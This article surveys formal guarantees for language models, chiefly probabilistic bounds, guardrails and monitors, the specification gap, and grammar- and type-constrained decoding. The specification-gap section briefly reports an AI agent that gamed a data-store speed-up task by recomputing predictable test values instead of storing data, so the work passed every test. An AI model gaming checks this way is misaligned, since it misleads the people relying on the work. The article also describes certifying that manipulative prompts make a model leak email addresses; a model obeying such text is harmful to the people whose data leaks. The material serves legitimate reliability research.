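# What can be proved about language models, from grammatical output to aligned values

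## What a guarantee about a language model consists of

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software around it picks one piece, appends it and repeats the process. Companies use these models to answer customers, write code and operate other software, and they decide whether a model is fit for the job mostly by trying many inputs and counting the failures. One such test is "red-teaming", in which people attack a model on purpose to find its faults. As Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, it shows only that the attacks people tried have failed, not that others would.

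A guarantee here means a statement about a model's output or behaviour that can be proved from stated assumptions to hold, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Such guarantees exist for modest properties, such as every answer obeying the rules of a data format. They become rarer and more conditional as the property gets closer to what people mostly care about, such as truthfulness or good values.

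### The model as a probability distribution

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A modern model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, according to *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). For the purposes of proof, a language model is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as defined in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). One special token means "stop".

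The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × P(stop | x, y₁ … yₙ)

Suppose an online shop uses a model as its customer-service assistant, and a customer asks whether a parcel has left. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, then a comma 0.8, then "today" 0.5, then the stop token 0.95. The customer gets the answer "Yes, today" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.342, or about one time in three.

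*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite texts. This is nearly equivalent to defining it by its next-token probabilities. The exception, which is the subject of *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022), is that next-token probabilities can add up to 1 at every step and still leave some probability to texts that never end. If the stop token has probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the text has a 1/2 chance of never ending. Real systems cut answers off at a maximum length, which prevents endless texts but leaves some answers incomplete.

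*Decoding* is the procedure that turns the probabilities into a text. A bound proved for one decoding procedure need not hold for another, so Suresh and colleagues require the decoding strategy to stay the same throughout. Suppose, for example, that three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the 10% token begins an insult. Plain sampling produces the insult one time in ten. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so it never produces the insult. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, so k = 2 also rules out the insult. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which lowers the insult's probability to about 2%.

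### Object, property, range, assumptions

A guarantee about a language model has four parts. The first is its object, which may be one text, the distribution of answers to one prompt, the model inside a larger system, or the process that trained the model. The second is the property the object should have; a formal statement of the property is a *specification*. The third is the range of cases covered, which may be every output, every input in a given set, or an average over a population. The fourth is the set of assumptions the guarantee depends on. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask for much the same list from anyone who offers an assurance about a guardrail (a filter on a model's output): the policy, the outputs or actions covered, the assumptions, and the evidence for any claim beyond the proof.

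Here are six things the shop might like to establish about its assistant.

- This answer is valid JSON (a common format for structured data).
- The probability of a toxic answer to the prompt "Where is my parcel?" is at most 0.1%.
- No prompt whatever raises the probability of a particular forbidden answer above one in a billion.
- On average over customers like last month's, at most 2% of answers misstate the shop's terms.
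- The payment system never pays out more than €50 without an employee's approval, whatever the model writes.
- With probability at least 95% over the choice of training examples, the trained model errs on at most 10% of new cases.

A short program can check the JSON statement by reading the text, regardless of how the model works, but it must check each new answer separately. The parcel statement covers every answer the model might give to one prompt, but no longer applies if the customer words the question differently. Gross and colleagues verify even narrower statements, which cover only answers to one prompt that stay within a maximum length and use only the most likely tokens at each step. If those tokens hold 90% of the probability at each step, the check may cover as little as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability after ten steps.

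Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of every-prompt statement in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, where support bots are among the examples. Their basic *certificate* (a checkable result that a property holds) is a number ε for a single answer y, such that no prompt makes the model produce y with probability above ε. Covering a whole forbidden set would require adding up these numbers for all its members, and nobody can list them all. Emde and colleagues instead bound the worst single answer in a finite dataset of forbidden answers, which stands in for the full set. They calculate that a deployer who handles ten requests a second and tolerates one bad answer a year needs an ε of around 10⁻⁹. That calculation applies to a bound on the total probability of all forbidden answers. If 10⁻⁹ bounds each answer separately and there are a million forbidden answers,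 the total could still be as high as one in a thousand.

A guarantee about an average, called a *marginal guarantee*, holds over all cases together but may fail badly for a particular group. Suppose one customer in twenty writes in Polish, and the assistant misstates the terms in 40% of its answers to them and in none of its other answers. The average error rate is 2%, and the guarantee still holds. It also requires next month's customers to resemble last month's (the technical condition is exchangeability). A bound that holds for every prompt also holds for any average over prompts, whoever the customers are, but a bound on an average may not hold for every prompt.

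The €50 statement is about the payment system. It holds whatever the model outputs, as long as no payment can bypass the check. This is perhaps the most useful of the six statements for an assistant with access to money, though it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will be polite.

The guarantee about training examples applies to the training procedure. If many shops trained assistants this way on independently drawn examples, no more than about one in twenty would end up with a model that errs more than 10% of the time. A particular shop cannot tell from the guarantee whether its own model is one of these.

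### Safety properties and soundness

Many proofs require the property to be a *safety property*, one of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Any violation of such a property shows up in some finite beginning of the text. "Never reveal another customer's email address" is a safety property, because once the address appears, no later text can undo the violation. "Mention the order number at some point" is not, because an answer that hasn't mentioned the number yet may still do so.

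Safety properties are useful because a checker can reject an answer at the first bad token. Suresh and colleagues use this to discard whole groups of answers at once, and token masking, which removes forbidden continuations before the model samples, relies on it too. Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce safety properties and no others, a result that Amer and colleagues take up.

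A method is *sound* if everything it certifies is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The claim that a probability lies between 0 and 1 is sound but *vacuous*, meaning too weak to be useful. Amer and colleagues give a similar example using guards, their formal version of guardrails. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, so a guard that blocks everything is sound. A guard is permissive if it passes every permitted output, and exact if it is both sound and permissive. In general, no guard can be exact for the policies that computer scientists call undecidable.

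Soundness does not have to come from the language model either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats a model as a prover that may fail to find a proof of a true statement, but has probability zero of producing a valid proof of a false one, because Rocq, a program that checks proofs step by step, would reject it. A proof that passes the check is therefore valid however unreliable the model is, provided the *trusted base* is correct. The trusted base includes the checker, the specification, the assumed behaviour of the hardware, and whatever else the proof takes for granted.

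### Guarantees with a probability attached

The probability of a toxic answer is the average score over all possible answers, where a toxic answer scores 1, any other answer scores 0, and each score is weighted by the answer's probability. Summing over all texts is generally infeasible for a modern model, so the standard approach is to sample answers from the model and take the mean of their scores. Re and colleagues set out to refine this approach.

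That mean is an estimate. Turning it into a guarantee requires adding a margin and stating how often the margin will fail. The guarantee usually takes the form "with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, the error is at most ε". This is called a *PAC bound*, for "probably approximately correct". Suppose the shop draws 3,000 independent answers to one prompt and finds none of them toxic. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, a sample with no toxic answers would turn up less than 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05). The shop may therefore state a bound with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, where ε is the rate of bad answers still possible and δ is the chance of drawing a misleading sample. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion answers with none toxic, which is one reason to want proofs that do not rely on sampling.

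The two kinds of statement can also be combined. Suresh and colleagues drew 50 manipulative texts from a fixed distribution, put each in front of a request for somebody's email address, and gave the result to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For 29 of the 50, they proved that the model leaks an address from a known list at least 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, between 43.2% and 71.8% of all texts in that distribution would be certified as risky in the same way. The 10% bound is certain for each of the 29 prompts, so the 95% confidence level reflects only the random draw of the 50 texts. Neither figure applies to manipulative texts from other sources.

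One more quantity recurs, in training as well as in proofs. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

If the shop's original model approves a refund in 10% of cases and a retrained one in 20%, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Re and colleagues describe a common method of training on human feedback that penalises this divergence to keep the new model close to a reference model.

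KL divergence is an average, so it protects poorly against rare events. If retraining raises the probability of one disastrous answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged, the divergence is about 0.013, less than a third of the figure for the refunds. Emde and colleagues instead use the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same answer, which would be a million in this case.

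### The specification gap

Proofs establish formal properties, but the properties people want from a language model are rarely formal. The *specification gap* is the difference between the property proved and the property wanted.

Suresh and colleagues, for example, prove bounds on the probability that a model writes toxic text. They count an answer as toxic if Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scores any beginning of it above 0.5, even if the finished answer would score lower. The proofs need a criterion like this because they require a definite yes or no for every text. The bounds are sound for this property, but whether they are also bounds on toxicity itself depends on how well the classifier detects it.

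Automatic labels can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with toxicity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared them with the votes of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among the comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more; a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Overall agreement with human labels does not reveal this bias. Customer-service answers use "you" often, so a proof that relies on such a labeller might wrongly classify a civil assistant as toxic. However, the effect did not appear when Yue and Vance tested Haiku on dialogues with chatbots.

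Harm can also be defined by example. Kezins and colleagues hold that "harmful behaviour" has no natural formal definition for text, so they took about 10,000 toxic prompts, recorded the numbers that a classifier computes internally for each one, drew a box around those numbers, and counted everything inside it as harmful. For a classifier built on the model Llama-3.1-8B, the box contained only 23% of the harmful examples that had not been used to construct it. The attempt to prove that the classifier flags everything in the box failed, but even a successful proof would not have covered most of the harmful examples.

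Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish two gaps: written requirements only approximate what people want, and the assumed environment only approximates the world. A proof that a program meets its requirements in the assumed environment closes neither gap. In their example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a data store. Its program achieved six times the throughput by recomputing the predictable test values on request instead of storing them. No correctness test caught this, and the written requirements did not say that the store had to keep its data. Proofs have the same weakness as these tests. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, note that a proof of something narrower than the request passes every check.

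Apparently, one cannot prove that the gap is closed. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models repair software and prove the repair correct, acknowledges that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches an informal intention, and instead uses tests designed to break the specification. *AutoAssumption* (2026) leaves the matter to a human reader, because Lean, another proof checker, checks the proof against the statement but cannot check whether the statement means what was intended. Amer and colleagues add that a filter that follows its policy exactly can still do harm through what it withholds, such as a warning the user needed.

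### Levels of property

The gap is very large for human values but very small for JSON, because the format's published definition is more or less what everybody wants. This suggests sorting properties into *levels*, by how hard they are to write down formally and to check. A later level does not always include the earlier ones, since an assistant with impeccable values might still produce broken JSON. Nor is it always harder to guarantee. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action and can stop it enforces a ban on specified actions exactly, but that no procedure can decide for every program, from its text alone, whether it would take a banned action.

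| Level | Property | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical output | The text obeys a formal grammar | Every finished output | The grammar is right and the answer is not cut off |
| Generated programs | The program has the right types or meets its specification | Every input to that program | The specification captures what the user wanted |
| An agent's actions | No forbidden action takes place | Everything the model might write | Every action passes through the check |
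| Answers to one prompt | The probability of a bad answer stays within a bound | All answers to that prompt | A program can recognise a bad answer; decoding stays fixed |
| Altered prompts | The output, or a filter's verdict, stays the same | Every alteration within the certified radius (the largest change covered) | Real attacks stay within that radius |
| Factual and safe answers | The rate of false or unsafe answers stays within a bound | An average over cases | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases |
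| Generalisation | Error on new data stays close to error on training data | An average over new cases, with probability at least 1−δ over the training sample | Training data and new data come from the same source |
| The solution training selects | Simpler solutions win out, as measured by the learning coefficient (an effective complexity) | The limit of very large training sets | Training resembles Bayesian inference |
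| Weights and computation | The network computes a stated function or reaches a stated accuracy | Every input in a defined set, for fixed weights | The running system matches its mathematical description |
| Alignment with human values | The system does what people would want | Differs from result to result, often an idealised agent | The formal stand-in for human values is right |

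## Constrained decoding and grammatical validity

Grammatical output is the easiest level to guarantee, because a program can enforce a grammar while the model writes. This method, called *constrained decoding*, removes the tokens that would break the format at every step. Instructions in the prompt don't guarantee valid output. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for JSON with a limit of 120 tokens, and only 56% of its answers parsed.

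### From a grammar to a mask

A *formal grammar* is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of characters belong to a format. Those strings make up the grammar's *language*. For simple formats, such as dates or order numbers, a *finite-state automaton* can check whether a string belongs. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each character, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The languages that such automata can recognise are called *regular*.

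JSON isn't regular, because its brackets can nest to any depth and a fixed number of states can't count them. Its grammar is *context-free*, like the usual grammars for programming languages and for SQL, the database query language. A *pushdown automaton*, which is a finite-state automaton with a stack of symbols, can recognize a context-free language. For JSON, it adds a symbol to the top of the stack at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket, so the stack always shows which brackets are still open.

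The decoder repeats five steps:

1. It runs the automaton over the text so far, x, to find the current state and stack.
2. It collects the tokens that keep the text completable. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines these as the tokens v for which some further text y puts xvy in the language.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (*masking*).
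4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again (*renormalising*).
5. It samples a token and appends it. The stop token is available only when the text is already complete.

In symbols, if p is the model's own probability, the masked probability q is

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / α(x) for an allowed token v, and 0 for any other

where α(x) is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. Suppose the online shop's assistant must answer with a JSON object, but the model would open with a curly bracket only 2% of the time. Then α is 0.02 at the first step, and masking raises the bracket's probability to 1.

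### Tokens that straddle the grammar

The hard part is finding the allowed tokens quickly. In practical parsing tools, a *lexer* groups characters into *terminals*, such as names, numbers and brackets, and a *parser* checks the order of the terminals. A language model's tokens don't line up with these terminals. In {"shipped": true}, one token may contain both the closing quotation mark and the colon, while the word "shipped" may be split into two tokens.

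Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate the problem with a toy grammar. Terminal B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, terminal C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and the two must alternate, starting with B. Suppose the text so far is "ab". The token "ac" finishes the B and starts a C, so the decoder should allow it. The token "aba" finishes the B but follows it with another B before starting a third terminal, so the decoder should mask it.

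Their engine, GreatGramma, works out in advance which sequences of terminals could result from each combination of lexer state and vocabulary token. The parser always accepts some of these sequences and always rejects others, whatever is on its stack, so during generation the engine checks only the sequences whose validity depends on the stack.

The alternative is to do more of the work during generation. For a simplified Java grammar and a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, the engine Outlines took 2.4 seconds to prepare but then more than 15 seconds per token. SynCode, another engine, took 46 minutes to prepare and then 50 milliseconds per token. GreatGramma took a little over four minutes to prepare and then 25 milliseconds per token.

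These engines are part of the trusted base, and they have bugs. Park and colleagues found that SynCode masked some valid tokens in the Go programming language, and that the version of XGrammar they tested crashed, looped or failed to compile on all three of their programming-language grammars. GreatGramma has a known fault in its lexer, which always reads two closing angle brackets as a single operator, even where they end a nested type in Java. Wrongly masking a valid token puts some valid texts out of reach but doesn't let invalid text through, whereas wrongly allowing an invalid token would break the guarantee.

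### What masking guarantees, and the token limit

If the engine is correct, every prefix it produces can be completed to a valid text, and every text that ends with the stop token is valid. This guarantee holds for any prompt and any model, but it covers only syntax. A grammatical SQL query may still retrieve the wrong data, and a grammatical program may still add a number to a word. Type-constrained decoding extends the mask to type errors like the second example.

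Masking also does not guarantee that the text will end. Collura and colleagues use the example of a language of balanced brackets followed by a single x. If the limit is three tokens, masking allows three opening brackets in a row, since each prefix could still be completed with more tokens. The limit then cuts the text off, leaving it invalid. In the JSON test with 120 tokens, four masking engines produced text that parsed in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the engine and the model.

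Collura and colleagues' decoder, SWYB, also tracks the distance to acceptance, meaning the number of tokens still needed to finish. In the bracket language, the distance is 1 at the start, 2 after one opening bracket and 3 after two. With a limit of three tokens, a second opening bracket would leave only one token when three are needed, so SWYB rejects it, and the only possible outputs are "x" and "()x".

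Real grammars allow infinitely many different stacks, so SWYB computes distances in advance for stacks up to a chosen height H. It prices each terminal at the number of tokens in its shortest form and adds up the prices along the cheapest route to a complete text. The result, d, is an upper bound on the number of tokens needed. The theorem has two parts:

- Every text that SWYB returns belongs to the language.
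- If d at the start is no greater than the token limit T, SWYB returns at least one text.

The proof is by induction on the steps. If a partial text can be completed within the remaining tokens, the decoder has a known completion and always includes its next token among the candidates. The decoder discards every candidate that cannot be completed in time, so at least one that can be remains. If d exceeds T at the start, SWYB reports that it cannot certify a completion, though a shorter one may still exist because d is only an upper bound.

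For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Collura and colleagues report these percentages. The temporal-logic task is to translate instructions for drones into formulas about the order of events.

| Task | Measure | No constraint | SynCode | SWYB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Parses | 56.4 | 88.0 | 100 |
| JSON | Has the required fields and types | 49.4 | 77.0 | 100 |
| SQL | Parses | 96.2 | 98.1 | 100 |
| SQL | Returns the right data | 46.3 | 39.6 | 51.5 |
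| Temporal logic | Parses | 94.6 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Temporal logic | Means the right thing | 9.6 | 15.2 | 22.1 |

The distance calculation probably doesn't explain all of SWYB's lead in the second row. When Collura and colleagues raised the limit to between 512 and 4,096 tokens, the other constrained decoders produced JSON that parsed at least 95% of the time, but only 79% to 93% of the answers had the required fields and types. Collura and colleagues attribute the failures to decoders that keep opening nested structures without a signal to close them. But an answer that parses is complete, so if it has the wrong fields, the decoder cannot have fully enforced the required structure. SWYB used a separate grammar for each required structure, which may explain part of its lead.

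SWYB is also slower. An SQL query took 6.3 seconds instead of 0.5. This was after a one-off preparation that took 3 hours and 40 minutes and covers up to three nested queries.

The SQL results depend heavily on SWYB's distance-based scoring and its beam search, which normally keeps the four best partial texts at each step. When Collura and colleagues removed both, all the queries still parsed, but only 26.0% returned the right data. This was far fewer than with no constraint at all, so forcing a model into a format can evidently make its answers worse.

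### How masking distorts the model's choices

The mask causes part of the damage because it allows any token that has a valid continuation, however unlikely the model is to write that continuation.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the only valid continuation has probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask removes neither. The decoder must then take the one valid continuation, however unlikely, so it produces the A text 90% of the time.

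If the model writes freely, it produces the A text with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the B text with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. After we discard the invalid texts, A's share is 0.009/0.099, or about 9%. This procedure *conditions* the model on validity, which preserves the relative probabilities of the valid texts. Masking changes the odds from ten to one for B to nine to one for A.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for sampling from the conditioned model one token at a time:

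p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

Here h is the survival probability, the chance that the model will produce a valid text if it writes freely from that point. In the example, h is 0.01 after A and 0.099 at the start, which gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.01/0.099, the same 9%. Masking replaces h with 1 if a valid text is still possible and 0 if it is not. The exact rule is rarely usable because computing h means summing over all possible continuations. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the finding to speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation in which a process that uses less compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them.

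Reddy and colleagues measure the cost of masking with the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own. At a single step the cost is ln(1/α(x)). For a whole text it is

KL(masked ‖ model) = E[ ln(1/α(x₁)) + ln(1/α(x₂)) + … + ln(1/α(x_T)) ]

where x_t is the text before step t and E is the average over texts that the masked decoder writes. In the example, α is 1 at the first step, then 0.01 after A or 0.9 after B. The cost is therefore 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln(1/0.9), or 4.155.

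Masking's distortion accounts for only 1.84 of that divergence. Any method that produces only valid texts must diverge from the original model by at least ln(1/0.099) = 2.313, and the conditioned model achieves this minimum. The distinction matters because a large divergence can leave the relative probabilities of the valid answers unchanged. For example, if every valid answer starts with a curly bracket, and the model gives that bracket a probability of one in a thousand, forcing the bracket produces a divergence of 6.9 without changing those relative probabilities.

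### Sampling closer to the conditioned model

Rejection sampling, which throws away invalid texts, is exact. It needs about ten attempts per valid text in the example, but would need about a million if only one in a million of the model's texts were valid.

In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed *grammar-aligned decoding*, which aims to sample from the conditioned model without starting from scratch each time. Their algorithm, ASAp, records the dead ends it reaches and makes later samples less likely to head towards them. It improves slowly as it samples. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because running it to convergence would have taken too long. At that point, it was further from the conditioned model than plain masking was on 11 of 14 grammars. On a full SQL grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

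*Sequential Monte Carlo* runs several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a way to control language models, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) built a version for code and other formal languages. At each step, the decoder extends each particle under the mask and multiplies its weight by α(x). Periodically, it resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, so that those with high weights are duplicated and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

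With ten particles in the example, typically nine begin with A and one with B. After the next step, each A particle has weight 0.01 and the B particle has weight 0.9. The A particles together have 0.09 of the total weight of 0.99, which is the correct 9%. About a third of the time, though, all ten particles begin with A, and reweighting cannot recover B. Loula and colleagues note that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the conditioned distribution and the masked one.

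On a test of translating questions into SQL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.1% with no constraint, 55.9% with masking, and 59.7% when the weights corrected the distortion from masking. The full method also checked that each column belonged to the tables in the query, and reached 62.0%. The correction added less than four points, and Loula and colleagues suggest the distortion may be milder for such tasks than for ordinary prose.

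Checks on meaning can matter far more. On a task of stating a planning goal formally, masking alone scored 8.6%, while the full method, which also simulated the plan to check whether it reached the goal, scored 41.9%. But in *Making AI-generated code more accurate in any language* (Zewe, 2025), João Loula says it is "much easier to enforce structure than meaning", because checking the meaning of code requires running it.

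Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by estimating h with a small trained model called SHIM. They have the language model write 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and record which are valid. They then train SHIM on these answers to predict validity from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the candidate token, all of which a masking engine already has. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by its estimate. It never adds a token that the mask has removed, so the grammatical guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor.

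The 14 grammars in the main test describe formulas about fixed-length binary numbers. The average KL divergence from the conditioned model was 0.165 with SynCode's masking and 0.038 with a simple version of SHIM. SHIM also reduced the average time per answer from 3.0 to 2.5 seconds, perhaps because the answers became shorter. ASAp took 16.6 seconds. SHIM came closer to the conditioned model than masking on three of four SQL queries, but did worse on the only query that joined two tables.

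These divergences probably understate the distortion, because Özgü and colleagues compared the distributions only over valid texts that the model itself had produced in 1,000 attempts. Masking distorts most when it favours valid texts that the model would almost never write, and most of those would be missing from the comparison.

### What a strict format costs

Even a perfect sample from the conditioned model may be a poor answer if the model reasons badly in the required format. Reddy and colleagues measured this effect on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-14B solved 76.0% of them in free text, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON format, and 47.6% when masking also enforced the format. Across six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The format included a list of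 steps before the answer, so lack of room to reason doesn't explain the drop.

The comparison changes if an answer counts only when it is both correct and in the right format. By that measure, the same model scored 47.0% with prompting alone and 47.6% with masking, and the other five models showed similarly small differences. Enforcing JSON therefore does little harm when the software receiving the answers can read only JSON, although the model would have given better answers in prose.

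Masking may be essential when the format is unfamiliar. In FOLIO, models must translate an argument into formal logic, and a theorem prover checks the result. None of the six models answered more than 1% of cases correctly with prompting alone, but they scored between 15% and 23% with masking.

Reddy and colleagues' remedy, *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*, lets the model write a free draft first, then produce the final answer under the mask with the draft in its context. When the draft contains the solution, the required tokens are more likely, so α is larger and masking changes less. A one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

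The extra computation a draft takes doesn't alone explain the gain. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 13 constrained answers raised the average for ordinary masking from 64% to 73%, while a single draft followed by one constrained answer reached 78%.

Drafting recovers only part of the loss on harder problems. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B scored 58.6% with a draft, 11 points higher than with masking alone but 17 points lower than in free text. A gap that large suggests that something also goes wrong when the model turns its draft into the final answer.

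A model can also learn to work within a particular grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains models by reinforcement learning on their own valid outputs, without giving them correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by its probability given the input and by the input's probability given the output. The second score discourages fluent but uninformative outputs. The mask still applies when the trained model is used, so its outputs remain valid.

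Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, the training improved on greedy decoding under the same grammar by an average of 9.8 points. The largest gain was in translating English into glosses, a written notation for sign language. On that task, the smallest model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 0.342 to 0.570. After training, generating an answer takes no more computation than ordinary greedy decoding, but each new grammar requires more training.

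The training did not always give the best score. On classifying scientific abstracts, the smallest model scored 0.400 after training, while the untrained model scored 0.442 with ten samples, reweighted to correct the distortion and to favour outputs from which the input could be recovered. On the sign-language task, the same kind of sampling scored 0.302, below greedy decoding at 0.339. Sampling that follows a small model's probabilities more closely doesn't help much if the model gives high probability to poor outputs.

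### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in any order, so a partial text may have gaps in the middle. Ordinary parsers cannot check such a text. An earlier method for these models treats each gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method may therefore accept a closing bracket that leaves a single blank inside the brackets of a C "for" statement. The grammar requires at least two semicolons there, so the text can never become valid.

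Their own method, LAVE, uses the model's predictions to fill the blanks before a proposed token in up to ten different ways. An ordinary parser then checks whether each result can be extended to a valid text, and LAVE accepts the token if at least one can. LAVE therefore never accepts a token that rules out a valid text, but it may reject a good token if none of its attempts works.

Zhang and colleagues tested LAVE with four models on C++, Java, Go, JSON and a notation for molecules. Between 89% and 99.7% of the outputs were valid at the first attempt, compared with 56% to 90% without constraints. LAVE's definition of reliability ignores the maximum output length, which was 256 tokens in these tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures in Java, the most verbose of the languages, to programs that reached this limit before they were complete.

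## Generated programs: types, specifications and machine-checked proofs

A program can obey the grammar of its language and still fail to compile. The compiler for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, also checks *types*, meaning what kind of value each expression has and what the program may do with it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of the compilation errors in model-written TypeScript are purely syntactic, and the rest break the type rules. A program that compiles may still compute the wrong thing, and ruling that out requires a specification of what the program should do.

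Software can enforce these properties while the model writes, as it does with grammars, or it can check the finished program.

### Types as a mask

Niels Mündler and colleagues extended masking to TypeScript's types in 2025. Their decoder keeps a token only if the program so far can still become well typed. An ordinary type checker can't decide this because it checks finished programs. For example, if `name` is a piece of text, `3 * name` is an error, but the model may continue it to `3 * name.length`, which multiplies 3 by the number of characters and is valid.

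Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, ask the same question about any constraint on a program's meaning: can the text so far still be completed? Their tool, ChopChop, answers it by reasoning about the set of all programs that begin with that text. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and the model has written "1+2". ChopChop proceeds as follows:

1. It works out how the last piece of text might continue. The 2 may be a finished number or the start of a longer one.
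2. It builds a description of every program that begins this way. There are infinitely many, but the description is finite because it can refer to itself ("a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number").
3. It removes every program that contains an even number, then every program with an odd total.
4. It checks whether any program is left.

Here 1+221 is left, so the model may continue. If the model proposes a second plus sign, the 2 becomes a finished even number and no program is left after step 3, so ChopChop rejects the plus sign. The user writes only the grammar and the two removal rules.

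### Why richer properties are harder to enforce

For a context-free grammar, a parser can tell exactly whether a partial text can be completed. Nagy and colleagues point out that for properties of a program's meaning, this question is undecidable in general, even when any single finished program is easy to check. Trying completions one after another will eventually find one with the required property if it exists, but the search may never end otherwise.

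Checking a finished output can be much easier than deciding whether a valid one exists. Suppose the output must be a list of whole numbers that solves a given polynomial equation. Checking a list takes a little arithmetic, but deciding whether any solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for all equations. A decoder for this task would face that problem before writing the first digit.

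Type-safe decoding has a similar limit. A checker for partial programs is *complete* if it never rejects one that could still become valid, and *sound* if it never accepts one that can't. Nagy and colleagues cite a proof that no checker for their typed language can be both. ChopChop's type checker is complete, so it sometimes accepts a partial program that can't become valid. An ordinary type check on the finished program catches the failure, so everything ChopChop returns is well typed. Mündler and colleagues chose soundness instead, so their decoder rejects some valid programs.

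A stronger property isn't always harder to enforce, though. ChopChop can also restrict a model to programs equivalent to a reference program, which is useful for tidying code without changing what it does. It counts two programs as equivalent only if a fixed set of rewriting rules, such as swapping a+b for b+a, turns one into the other. Under this definition the checker is sound and complete, which no checker can be for program equivalence in general.

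*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) attaches logical rules to a grammar. These rules can require equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, as in "aabbcc", which a context-free grammar alone cannot do. A rule counts the letters in each run and rejects the text if the counts differ. The rules can also describe a situation outside the text. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a grammar ensures only that each line of a plan reads like an action, while the added rules also forbid picking up a block when the hand is full. In the worst case, the time needed to check such rules can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

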